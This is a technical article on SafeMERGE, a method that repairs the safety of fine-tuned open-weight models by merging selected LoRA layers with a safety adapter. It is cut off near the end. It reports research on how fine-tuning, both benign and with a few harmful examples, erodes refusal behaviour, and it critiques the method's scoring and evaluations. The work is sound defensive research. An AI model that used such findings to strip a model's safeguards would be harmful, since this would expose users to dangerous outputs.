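# SafeMERGE: restoring the safety of fine-tuned language models by merging selected LoRA layers

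## What problem does SafeMERGE address?

SafeMERGE is a method for repairing a language model that has become less safe through fine-tuning, the extra training that fits a general model to a particular task. It scores each part of the model that fine-tuning changed. If a part scores low, SafeMERGE blends its change with one from a second copy of the model, trained on dangerous requests paired with safe answers. Aladin Djuhera and Holger Boche of the Technical University of Munich developed the method with Swanand Kadhe, Farhan Ahmed and Syed Zawad of IBM Research.

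Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues introduced the method in *SafeMERGE* (March 2025). They presented it that year at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with results for two models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. Their longer paper (2026), published in the Findings of ACL, a computational-linguistics venue, adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and three telecommunications tasks. All four models are small, date from 2023 and 2024, and have weights that anyone can download.

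### How harmless training data weakens refusal

A pretrained language model continues text and does not consistently refuse requests. In safety alignment, developers train it further on example conversations and human judgments of which answers are better, so that it refuses harmful requests or answers them safely. Llama-2-7B is a base model, which has not had this training, and Llama-2-7B-Chat is its aligned version.

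Further training can undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first did this deliberately, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50%. They then trained the original model for a single pass on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with no harmful intent, and the rate still rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on Alpaca raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. SafeMERGE addresses this accidental damage, and the paper reports no tests against the deliberate kind.

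Their own leading example is school mathematics. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and its accuracy on such problems rose from 22.7% to 27.4%. On DirectHarm, a set of 400 plainly harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers went from 5.0% to 27.8%, or from 20 requests to about 111. The other models and tasks show the same direction with very different sizes:

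| DirectHarm harmfulness rate (%) | Original | After GSM8K | After PubMedQA (biomedicine) | After TeleData (telecom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0 | 27.8 | 12.5 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3 | 28.3 | 23.5 | 27.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 25.3 | 26.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 | 29.7 |

The amount of fine-tuning data poorly predicts how much safety a model loses. According to *SafeCOMM* (2025), a related study by Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, largely the same team, the telecom dataset TeleQnA has about 8,000 questions and TSpecLLM has 80, of which the team kept a fifth for testing. Yet Llama-2-7B-Chat ended up at 12.3% on DirectHarm after fine-tuning on TeleQnA and 12.9% after fine-tuning on TSpecLLM. *SafeCOMM* suggests that format may be a cause, since telecom data is full of lists, tables and formulas, and earlier work had found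 that training on examples in such formats can shift a model's weights in directions similar to those produced by harmful examples.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the damage more widely in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, which introduced a software library called SafeTune. They fine-tuned four aligned models with the same training recipe on different kinds of data and measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven test sets. Fifteen of the 16 resulting checkpoints (saved states of a model) refused less often than before fine-tuning. Mathematics data lowered the refusal rate by 0 to 5.6 percentage points, while general instruction data lowered it by 26 to 44. Code data lowered it by only 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B but by 64.5 for Llama-3.2-3B.

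Fine-tuning on mathematics reduces safety only slightly in those figures, but much more in the GSM8K column above. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was tested in both studies, lost 2.8 points of refusal in Seth and colleagues' study, while its DirectHarm rate rose by 17 points in the study by Djuhera's team. The measures differ, but the training settings probably explain much of the gap. Seth and colleagues made one pass through the data, whereas Djuhera's team made six, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times as high. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates generally lead to larger losses of safety.

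The prompt template, the fixed wording that surrounds every user's message, also affects how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K for six passes, using different templates. The rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm rose from 2.75% to 11.0% with a bare chat template and from 4.75% to 46.4% with the Alpaca dataset's template. They used a different judge, so their rates are not exactly comparable with the 27.8% above. But that figure is clearly one of a wide range of possible results, and a different template might have left SafeMERGE with much less or much more to repair.

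Researchers still disagree about why harmless data does this. Qi's team suggested forgetting, or a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Later explanations, collected in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), hold that alignment is superficial, acting mainly on the first few words of an answer and depending on a sparse set of weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning disrupts the pathway from the model's internal detection of danger to its output, but not the detection itself. They saw this disruption after only 100 harmless examples, and use the same account to explain why a few safety examples can restore refusal.

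That would help a method like SafeMERGE, because a repair would only have to restore a connection, not teach the model again what is dangerous. But Seth's team cites a finding that safety and skill do not separate cleanly in a model's weights. If so, any edit that restores one may disturb the other.

### LoRA, and arithmetic on weight changes

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to some of them. Take one weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA replaces it with

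*W*_LoRA = *W* + γ*AB*

where *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and γ is a fixed scaling number. Training touches only *A* and *B*. Their product, Δ*W* = *AB*, is the LoRA update. It has the same shape as *W*, but far fewer numbers determine it.

The saving is large because the rank *r* is small (8 in the SafeMERGE experiments). A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices together hold *r*(*d* + *k*) = 8 × 8192 = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. However, the update can change the matrix along at most eight independent directions.

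Djuhera and colleagues apply LoRA to two matrices in each transformer block, the repeating unit of these models. The two matrices, called the query projection and the value projection, are part of the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. Each adapted matrix counts as one LoRA layer, so Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 32 blocks, has 64 LoRA layers, and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct has 56. Llama's 64 pairs of thin matrices contain about 4.2 million numbers, or about 0.06% of the model. The paper gives the trainable share as roughly 1%, which doesn't match its stated settings. Together, the pairs form an adapter, a small file that a user can store separately from the model and add or remove.

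This separateness makes merging easy. Model merging combines several trained models into one by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. Two adapters that start from the same aligned model and use the same settings have updates of the same shape in the same places, so their numbers can simply be averaged. SafeMERGE works with an adapter trained on the user's task, whose updates are Δ*W*_f, and a safe adapter trained on harmful prompts with safe answers, whose updates are Δ*W*_s. The simplest merge is a weighted average:

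Δ*W*_merge = αΔ*W*_f + (1 − α)Δ*W*_s

Suppose the merging weight α is 0.8. If the task adapter raises a model weight by 0.010 and the safe adapter lowers it by 0.005, the merged layer raises it by 0.8 × 0.010 − 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.007.

Averaging the weights of two adapters does not guarantee an average of their behaviors, so only testing can show whether a merged model keeps both skills. The merge formula also gives the task adapter less weight as the safe adapter gets more. Merging every layer may therefore weaken the user's task training, even in layers where that training did not harm safety. SafeMERGE instead merges only some layers, which it picks with a score computed from the weights.

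### Defenses before, during and after fine-tuning

Developers can intervene at three points, and each requires control over something different. The first is before fine-tuning, when whoever aligns the model can try to make its refusals harder to undo, for instance by training it under artificial disturbances like those later fine-tuning might cause. Only the original developer, or someone willing to redo the alignment, can do this.

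During fine-tuning, the person running the training can mix safety examples into the task data or add a penalty for drifting away from the aligned model. Some measures at this stage take very little extra work. Lyu and colleagues trained with the bare chat template and added a safety instruction only when the model was in use, which reduced the DirectHarm rate from 11.0% to 1.1%. GSM8K accuracy fell from 33.4% to 30.0%, still well above the 20.3% the model scored under the bare template before fine-tuning.

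After fine-tuning, a model can still be repaired by editing its weights. Someone who downloads a checkpoint, or gets one from a colleague or contractor, often has neither the training data nor the budget to repeat the training. In Seth and colleagues' comparison, defenses applied during training need the fine-tuning data and take hours, while a weight patch takes seconds and needs only the damaged checkpoint and reference copies of the model. Other methods for repairing a finished model require more. Unlearning involves further training on examples of what the model should forget and keep, and steering leaves the weights unchanged but has to intervene every time the model generates text.

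SafeMERGE belongs to this last stage, but the user first needs the base model, the aligned model and a safe adapter, which must be trained. Djuhera and colleagues tried training it on between 100 and 2,500 safety examples. The adapter does not depend on the task, so one is enough for every fine-tuned version of the same aligned model. The researchers also wanted a method that works with popular open-source training software without modification, because many earlier defenses require custom training algorithms that few practitioners could implement.

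### How the experiments measure skill and safety

The task score is the model's accuracy on the task it was fine-tuned for. For GSM8K, one of the two main tasks, it is the share of problems where the model's final answer exactly matches the correct one. For PubMedQA, the other, it is the share of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research that the model classifies correctly.

Two sets of harmful prompts are used to test safety. DirectHarm, which Lyu and colleagues created as DirectHarm4, has 400 requests, 100 each on malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. They chose these categories because fine-tuned models had been especially likely to comply with such requests, and they left out all jailbreaking tricks, so a well-aligned model should refuse every request easily. For HexPhi, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 prompts, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI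 prohibit. Because neither set contains harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both. Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, therefore needs a separate test.

A second language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, grades the answers. According to Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page, it is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta fine-tuned to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. For unsafe content, its output also includes the type of hazard, from a list of 14 categories described on Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*. The harmfulness rate is the percentage of answers labeled unsafe, so lower is better. The harmfulness rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because an evasive or garbled answer can be labeled safe without being a refusal.

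NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4 gives in-house test results in which Llama Guard 3, the judge used here, caught about 65% of unsafe English answers, four points fewer than its successor. A judge that misses about a third of unsafe answers would understate the true rates, though it may do better on requests as blunt as DirectHarm's. As a check, Djuhera and colleagues graded the same defenses with Google's ShieldGemma-9B, which gave slightly lower rates and the same overall pattern.

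The models produced their answers by random sampling, so a second run would also give somewhat different rates. With 400 prompts, a measured rate of 7.5% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The jump from 5.0% to 27.8% is far larger than that, but a gap of one or two points between two repaired models is within the margin.

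## How does SafeMERGE choose and merge layers?

A SafeMERGE user usually already has a task adapter but still has to train the safe adapter. Djuhera and colleagues trained theirs on examples from a public dataset by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, applying it to the same layers of the aligned model as the task adapter.

They tried four amounts of safety data, with ten passes through each, and kept the adapter that gave the fewest harmful answers. With a safe adapter and no task training, the models had these rates:

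| DirectHarm harmfulness rate (%) | Original | 100 examples | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 15.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2 | 11.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

More data did not always help. Both Qwen models did best on DirectHarm with 500 examples, though the difference between 500 and 1,000 is too small to be meaningful. For the telecom tasks, the team used 1,000 examples throughout. They chose the safest adapters using the DirectHarm and HexPhi prompts. They later tested the repaired models on the same prompts, so those results may look slightly better than they would on new ones.

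### From weights to a score

In their introduction, the researchers describe the score as a comparison of layer activations, the numbers that a layer outputs as it processes text. Their equations contain only weights. No prompt passes through the model while SafeMERGE picks layers, so the choice cannot reflect how a layer responds to a dangerous request. For each LoRA layer, the steps are:

1. Subtract the base model's weight matrix from the aligned model's. The result is the alignment difference, *V* = *W*_aligned − *W*_base.
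2. Multiply *V* by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) and divide by its size: *C* = *VV*ᵀ/‖*V*‖. The size ‖*V*‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
3. Multiply the task adapter's update by *C*, and take the cosine between the result and the original update. This is the similarity score, ρ = cos(Δ*W*_f, *C*Δ*W*_f). The cosine treats each matrix as one long list of numbers, and equals 1 if the two lists point the same way, whatever their lengths.
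4. If ρ is below the threshold τ, replace the update with αΔ*W*_f + (1 − α)Δ*W*_s. Otherwise leave it alone.

The first three steps come from SafeLoRA, an earlier defense that replaces a low-scoring update with *C*Δ*W*_f. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced *V* and *C*. SafeMERGE differs in the last step, where it uses the safe adapter.

A toy example with two numbers per update shows the procedure. Let *V* be a 2 × 2 matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so alignment changed the first output much more than the second. *C* then multiplies the first number of an update by 9.95 and the second by 0.0995. Both τ and α are 0.7, and the safe update is (2, 0).

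| Task update | After multiplying by *C* | ρ | What SafeMERGE does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (9.95, 0.30) | 0.34 | merges: 0.7 × (1, 3) + 0.3 × (2, 0) = (1.3, 2.1) |
| (1, 1) | (9.95, 0.10) | 0.71 | keeps (1, 1) |

The update (1, 3) lies mostly in the second direction, which *C* shrinks almost to zero, so multiplying the update by *C* rotates it sharply. The merged update would score 0.54, still below the threshold, but SafeMERGE scores each layer only once.

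At the chosen thresholds, around 0.7, SafeMERGE merged roughly half of the LoRA layers: 28 of 64 in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the two Qwen models.

The weighted average of two rank-8 updates generally has rank 16, so an exact merge needs a larger adapter or must be added directly to the model's weights. Averaging the thin matrices *A* and *B* separately would keep the rank at 8, but their product would contain cross terms that pair one adapter's *A* with the other's *B*.

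Djuhera and colleagues also tried two more elaborate ways of merging. DARE, which randomly deletes part of an update and scales up the rest, made little difference. TIES drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts before combining the updates. With TIES, Llama-2's accuracy on PubMedQA was 55.2%, the same as before fine-tuning, compared with 72.2% for the plain average. Apparently TIES removed most of what the model had learned from fine-tuning.

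### What the score measures

SafeMERGE's formula does not match the researchers' description, which is that the method merges layers only when their updates become "sufficiently orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction". The following derivation is not in the paper, but it needs only the paper's definitions.

Any matrix *V* splits into a set of perpendicular output directions, its left singular vectors, each with a strength σᵢ, its singular value. The strength measures how much alignment changed the layer's output along that direction. Multiplying an update by *C* stretches its part along direction *i* by σᵢ²/‖*V*‖. Call the sum of an update's squared entries its energy, and let *e*ᵢ be the share of that energy along direction *i*, so that the shares add up to 1. The factor ‖*V*‖ cancels in the cosine, which leaves

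ρ = Σσᵢ²*e*ᵢ / √(Σσᵢ⁴*e*ᵢ)

For the update (1, 3), the shares are 0.1 and 0.9 and the strengths are 10 and 1. The score is (100 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) / √(10,000 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 10.9 / 31.6 = 0.34, as before.

The merging rule comes close to what the researchers intend when *V* has some strong directions of similar strength and the rest hardly matter. In that case, ρ is roughly the square root of the share of the update's energy in the strong directions. A threshold of 0.7 therefore merges a layer when less than about half of that energy lies where alignment changed the model most.

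But the formula contains only squares, so ρ is never negative and stays the same when every number in an update changes sign. It therefore cannot detect an "opposed" update. In the extreme case, the update −*V* turns the aligned model back into the base model and undoes all of its alignment, yet it scores 0.995 in the toy example, and SafeMERGE would keep it. A rank-8 update cannot equal −*V* in a real model, but it could reverse *V*'s eight strongest directions and still score close to 1 if those directions have similar strengths. A plain cosine between the update and *V* would detect the reversal, since it would be −1 for the update −*V*.

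Orthogonal updates can also go undetected. The update (0, 1) lies entirely in the weak direction and gets the maximum score of 1, because *C* shrinks it without turning it. Adding a little of the strong direction, to get (1, 10), lowers the score to 0.20. So a low score requires a mixture of strong and weak directions. Trained updates nearly always contain some of both, so this is probably a smaller problem in practice than the score's insensitivity to sign.

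*C* also reflects only a layer's outputs. Two updates that push the output the same way would get the same score, even if one responds to recipes and the other to malware requests. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also uses *V*'s input directions, and shrinks the parts of an update that fall outside *V*'s main input or output directions. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) objects to cosine similarity more generally, on the grounds that it doesn't discriminate well between very long lists of numbers, and proposes a different measure.

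SafeMERGE tests the cosine against one alternative, Euclidean distance, which also depends on the size of an update. Llama-3.1 scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 8.8% on DirectHarm with the cosine, and 42.1% and 17.4% with Euclidean distance. But 42.1% is far below even the 73.8% that the model scored on GSM8K before any fine-tuning, and Qwen-2 showed the same drop. It isn't obvious why averaging the wrong layers would make a model so much worse at arithmetic than it was to begin with, and the paper doesn't explain it, so I would be cautious about reading much into the comparison.

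### C as a substitute for a projection

A projection onto a set of directions keeps the part of an update that lies along them and removes the rest. Hsu and colleagues proposed *C* as a faster approximation of the standard projection formula, *Ĉ* = *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ. On an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, computing *C* took 0.0086 seconds, compared with 2.17 seconds for *Ĉ*.

The two behave quite differently. *Ĉ* treats all of *V*'s directions equally, however weak, while *C* weights each by the square of its strength. And in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model they used to compare the two, the query and value projections are square matrices. For a square *V*, the inverse in the formula exists only if *V* itself has an inverse, and then everything cancels:

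*Ĉ* = *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ = *VV*⁻¹(*V*ᵀ)⁻¹*V*ᵀ = *I*

*I* is the identity matrix, so projecting an update with it would return the same update, and every update would score 1. An exact version of SafeLoRA should therefore have no effect on safety.

In the reported results, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmfulness score of 4.66 after training on 100 harmful examples, on a scale from 1 to 5 with GPT-4 as the judge. SafeLoRA lowered this to 1.055 with *C* and to 1.18 with *Ĉ*. After training on the harmless Alpaca data, the score was 2.25 without a defense, 1.05 with *C* and 1.06 with *Ĉ*.

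If the algebra is right, the code behind the *Ĉ* figures must have computed something other than the identity. Rounding errors are one possible cause, since inverting a matrix with many tiny singular values is numerically unreliable. The exact projection therefore can't justify SafeMERGE's use of *C*. If *C* works, it is because it favors *V*'s strongest directions.

### Does V encode safety?

The contents of those directions therefore matter. *V* holds everything that developers changed when they turned a base model into an assistant, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this includes instruction tuning as well as safety. The quality of *V* also depends on how well the developers did this. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) got poor results from SafeLoRA with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model and had to use Zephyr-7B instead.

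In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether *V*'s strongest directions relate specifically to safety. They cite SafeMERGE among the work suggesting that these directions do. They fine-tuned each of five aligned Llama and Qwen models (about 1 to 7 billion parameters) once on 20,000 math problems and once on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then kept only the part of each update that lay in *V*'s strongest directions, and compared this with keeping only the part that lay in an equal number of *V*'s directions chosen at random.

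A harmful update did more damage when confined to the strongest half of *V*'s directions than to a random half, which suggests that closeness to *V* does not make an update safe. For Llama-2-7B, the harmfulness score was 2.61 out of 5 with the strongest half and 2.09 with a random half. Keeping the strongest half also helped the useful update, though less, with math accuracy of 26% against 25%. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the harmfulness scores were 1.92 and 1.78, and the accuracies 55% and 53%. The researchers concluded that any change in these directions has a large effect on behavior, good or bad.

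They also found that the energy of the updates was spread evenly over *V*'s directions, for both math and harmful training. If all the shares *e*ᵢ are about equal, ρ depends only on *V*'s strengths, and a harmful update scores nearly the same as a harmless one. SafeMERGE would then be choosing layers by a fixed property of the model rather than by how fine-tuning changed them. Djuhera and colleagues give one count of merged layers per model, not one per task, which would fit this, but they do not list the layers. However, Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights, and rank-8 updates may be less evenly spread.

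They also repeated the experiments on ten individual layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B and found none that separated safety from mathematical skill.

There is some evidence on the other side. Hsu and colleagues measured how close Llama-2's updates were to the same updates multiplied by *C*. They got 0.80 for Alpaca, 0.73 for dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, and 0.45 for purely harmful data. But their measure was based on distance, so it also falls when an update is larger. The SafeMERGE team built *V* for Qwen-2 from a model trained on 500 safety examples, and SafeLoRA selected mostly the same layers as with the ordinary *V*. This could mean that the ordinary *V* already captures safety, or that the selection hardly depends on what *V* contains.

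Much of this criticism applies less to SafeMERGE. SafeLoRA gets its repair from *V*, so it depends on *V* encoding safety. SafeMERGE uses *V* only to select layers, and the repair comes from an adapter trained directly on safe answers. Even a random selection of layers might make the model safer, because each merged layer would receive a share of the safe update. The safe adapter may also do little damage to the model's other abilities. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA produces updates nearly perpendicular to the model's own main directions. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that in safety-tuned models, math updates overlapped with the safety updates more than harmful updates did, so task and safety training may still interfere with each other.

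If the safe adapter accounts for the restored safety, though, the score may contribute little. Seth and colleagues note that the more narrowly a repair targets parts of a model, the more it depends on locating safety correctly. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would test whether the score helps, but the SafeMERGE paper doesn't include this comparison.

### Computing cost

The merging takes much less computation than fine-tuning and can run on an ordinary processor. Djuhera and colleagues estimate that the work grows in proportion to the number of LoRA parameters. This estimate is too low because it leaves out the products with *V*, which is as large as the full weight matrix. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, forming *C* takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, although the adapter has only 65,536 parameters for that matrix. A program could avoid forming *C* by multiplying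 the thin matrix *A* first by *V*ᵀ and then by *V*, which takes about half a billion operations.

The preparation takes more compute. Training a safe adapter on 1,000 examples for ten passes means processing 10,000 examples, compared with about 45,000 for six passes through GSM8K. SafeMERGE also needs the base model, but some developers release only the aligned version. For SafeLoRA, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on a few harmful examples, used the result in place of the base model, and got almost the same outcome.

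## How much safety does it restore, and what does it cost?

In the main experiment, Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned each of four models once on GSM8K and once on PubMedQA, giving eight settings. They used rank-8 LoRA throughout, with six passes through GSM8K and two through PubMedQA, whose training set is more than 20 times as large. They measured each model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after repair with SafeMERGE.

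| Harmfulness rate (%) | DirectHarm: Original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE | HexPhi: Original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 5.0 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1, PubMedQA | 11.3 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
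| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 18.2 | 26.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 17.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 14.2 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 17.8 | 8.7 |
| Average | 12.2 | 23.2 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 6.9 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the average DirectHarm rate, and SafeMERGE then reduced it to below its level before fine-tuning. SafeMERGE also narrowed the range across models, from 12.5–28.3% after fine-tuning to 7.5–11.1%.

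The repair cost almost nothing in task accuracy:

| Task score (%) | Original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 55.2 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 73.6 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Average of all eight settings | 60.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |

Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 scored between 78.4% and 79.5% on both tasks after SafeMERGE. Qwen-2 gained 2.8 points on GSM8K, but the test has 1,319 problems, and chance alone could produce a difference of about that size. It is therefore safer to conclude that SafeMERGE preserved what the models had learned than that it improved them.

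### Why a repaired model can be safer than the original

In six of the eight settings, the repaired model gave fewer harmful answers than the original. SafeMERGE can do this because the safe adapter adds safety training that the original model never had. On its own, that adapter lowered Qwen-2's DirectHarm rate to 6.8%, and the repaired Qwen-2 models came close to that. Llama-2 had less room to improve because it started at 5.0%, and it finished slightly above that.

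Comparing with the original model therefore makes the method look better on models whose developers aligned them less thoroughly. A stricter standard would be the original model plus the safe adapter. The four original models averaged about 5% on DirectHarm with that adapter, compared with 8.9% after task training and repair.

Djuhera and colleagues chose a separately trained safe adapter because merging a damaged model with its own aligned version would only make it as safe as that version. They point out that Llama-3.1's instruct model is noticeably less safe than Llama-2's chat model.

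The final model contains little of the safe adapter. For Llama-2 on GSM8K, the safe adapter supplied 20% of the update in each of the 28 merged layers, or about 9% averaged over all 64 layers. For Qwen-2, it supplied 30% in each of the 34 merged layers, or about 18% averaged over all 56.

### Results on telecom tasks

The team repeated the experiment on three telecom datasets, with a merging weight of 0.7 for every model. Another language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, compared the answers with the correct ones. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

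| Dataset | Task score (%): Original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE | DirectHarm (%): Original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleData | 33.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 12.2 | 32.0 | 9.8 |
| TeleQnA | 43.2 | 65.3 | 64.9 | 12.2 | 19.5 | 9.2 |
| TSpecLLM | 31.7 | 46.9 | 46.7 | 12.2 | 19.9 | 9.4 |

The pattern is the same as before, but the TSpecLLM task scores deserve little weight because the test set has only about 16 questions, so each answer is worth about six points.

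General safety prompts can miss damage that is specific to a field. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and general tests showed only a 4-point drop in refusals, but the model refused none of the adversarial prompts about fair lending. Djuhera and colleagues built a telecom safety test, TeleHarm, in *SafeCOMM*. Its 125 harmful requests, curated by experts, cover topics from radio equipment to customer privacy. Over three models and three datasets, the average harmfulness rate on TeleHarm rose from 4.9% to 18.3% after fine-tuning and fell to 5.0% after SafeMERGE. The safety examples were general, and the team saw no notable gain from adding refusals written for telecom.

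*SafeCOMM* also tests SafeMERGE on a much harder case: two public models, Llama-3-8B-Tele-it and Gemma-2B-Tele-it, that were further pretrained on large collections of telecom text and then instruction-tuned without safety examples. Both gave harmful answers to about 78% of DirectHarm requests. The team extracted LoRA layers from the models and applied SafeMERGE, which lowered the rates to 14.3% and 11.9%. TeleQnA accuracy fell by at most half a point. Both harmful-answer rates remained above those listed for the original models, 12.2% and 6.8%. The telecom models had so little safety left that the safe adapter must have supplied most of the improvement.

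### Choosing the threshold and the merging weight

A user can strengthen the repair by raising the threshold τ, which merges more layers, or by lowering the merging weight α, which gives the safe adapter a larger share of each merged layer. Both changes made the models safer but less accurate at their task. On GSM8K, the threshold that gave Djuhera and colleagues the best balance was lowest for Qwen-2 (0.65), a little higher for Llama-2 (0.7) and highest for Llama-3.1 (0.75), while *SafeCOMM* reports good results around 0.6. Merging as few as eight layers substantially reduced harmful answers.

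The best values of α were between 0.6 and 0.9. Weights that did not add up to 1 worked less well. Because τ and α affect each other, a user has to search over both, generating and grading answers to hundreds of harmful prompts for every combination. This search may well take more of the user's time than the merge itself.

Replacing the plain weighted average with DARE, the random-deletion method, changed task scores and harmfulness rates by at most 0.7 points. TIES worked well only for Llama-2 on GSM8K, where it gave 26.5% accuracy and a DirectHarm rate of 5.8%. In the other seven settings, the task score with TIES was within 2.4 points of the original model's. For example, Qwen-2.5 scored 56.7% on GSM8K with TIES, compared with 78.4% with the plain average and 54.6% before fine-tuning.

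Djuhera and colleagues suspect that TIES fails to suppress harmful directions and may even reinforce them. But in those seven settings, the DirectHarm rates also returned to within 2.5 points of the original model's, which suggests instead that TIES cancelled most of both adapters. Cancellation doesn't fully explain the results either, because the layers that SafeMERGE leaves alone should still have held their full task updates.

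The collapse in GSM8K accuracy when Euclidean distance replaced cosine similarity is just as puzzling. Qwen-2 scored 45.3%, 13 points below the untuned model, and Llama-3.1 fell even further below its own untuned score. Merging the wrong layers should hardly do more damage than merging all of them, and the researchers describe no such collapse when they merged every layer. Something else probably went wrong in the Euclidean runs, so they are weak evidence that cosine similarity is the better measure.

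### Does selecting layers help?

At τ = 1, SafeMERGE merges every layer and becomes an ordinary weighted average of the two adapters. In the paper's threshold plots for Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2, which include τ = 1, raising τ toward 1 improves safety and lowers the task score. For a given α, then, leaving some layers unmerged preserves accuracy.

That doesn't show that the similarity score picks the right layers. Merging every layer with less weight on the safe adapter could also preserve accuracy. For Llama-2, a weight of just under 9% in all 64 layers would give the safe adapter the same average weight as 20% in 28 layers. A fair test would include a full merge at that lower weight and a merge of randomly chosen layers, but the paper reports neither.

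The random control matters because changing fewer layers can help no matter which layers are chosen. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) studied which layers to train with LoRA, though it did not study safety repair. In Llama-3.2-1B, training a random subset of layers preserved the model's existing abilities better than training all of them, and choosing the subset by similarity preserved them better still. If merging works the same way, SafeMERGE could beat a full merge even if its score picked layers no better than chance.

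Results elsewhere are mixed on whether guided layer selection beats random selection. In *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), training eight random layers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 40.7% accuracy on a scheduling task, and training eight layers chosen based on their activations gave 39.8%, a difference well within the noise.

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) ran the control for a method closer to SafeMERGE. The method adds a reusable safety adapter to a fine-tuned model, but only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text. On Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the best-ranked 70% of layers gave fewer harmful answers than keeping a random 70%, with similar task accuracy. This shows that choosing specific layers can help a safety repair. But SafeGene ranks layers by running the model on real prompts, whereas SafeMERGE's score uses only weights, so the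 result can't be assumed to hold for SafeMERGE.

### How reliable are the measurements?

The average fall from 23.2% to 8.9% is much too large to be sampling noise. Smaller differences are less certain, because two measured rates near 10% can differ by chance by about 4 points with 400 prompts, and by about 4.6 points with HexPhi's 330.

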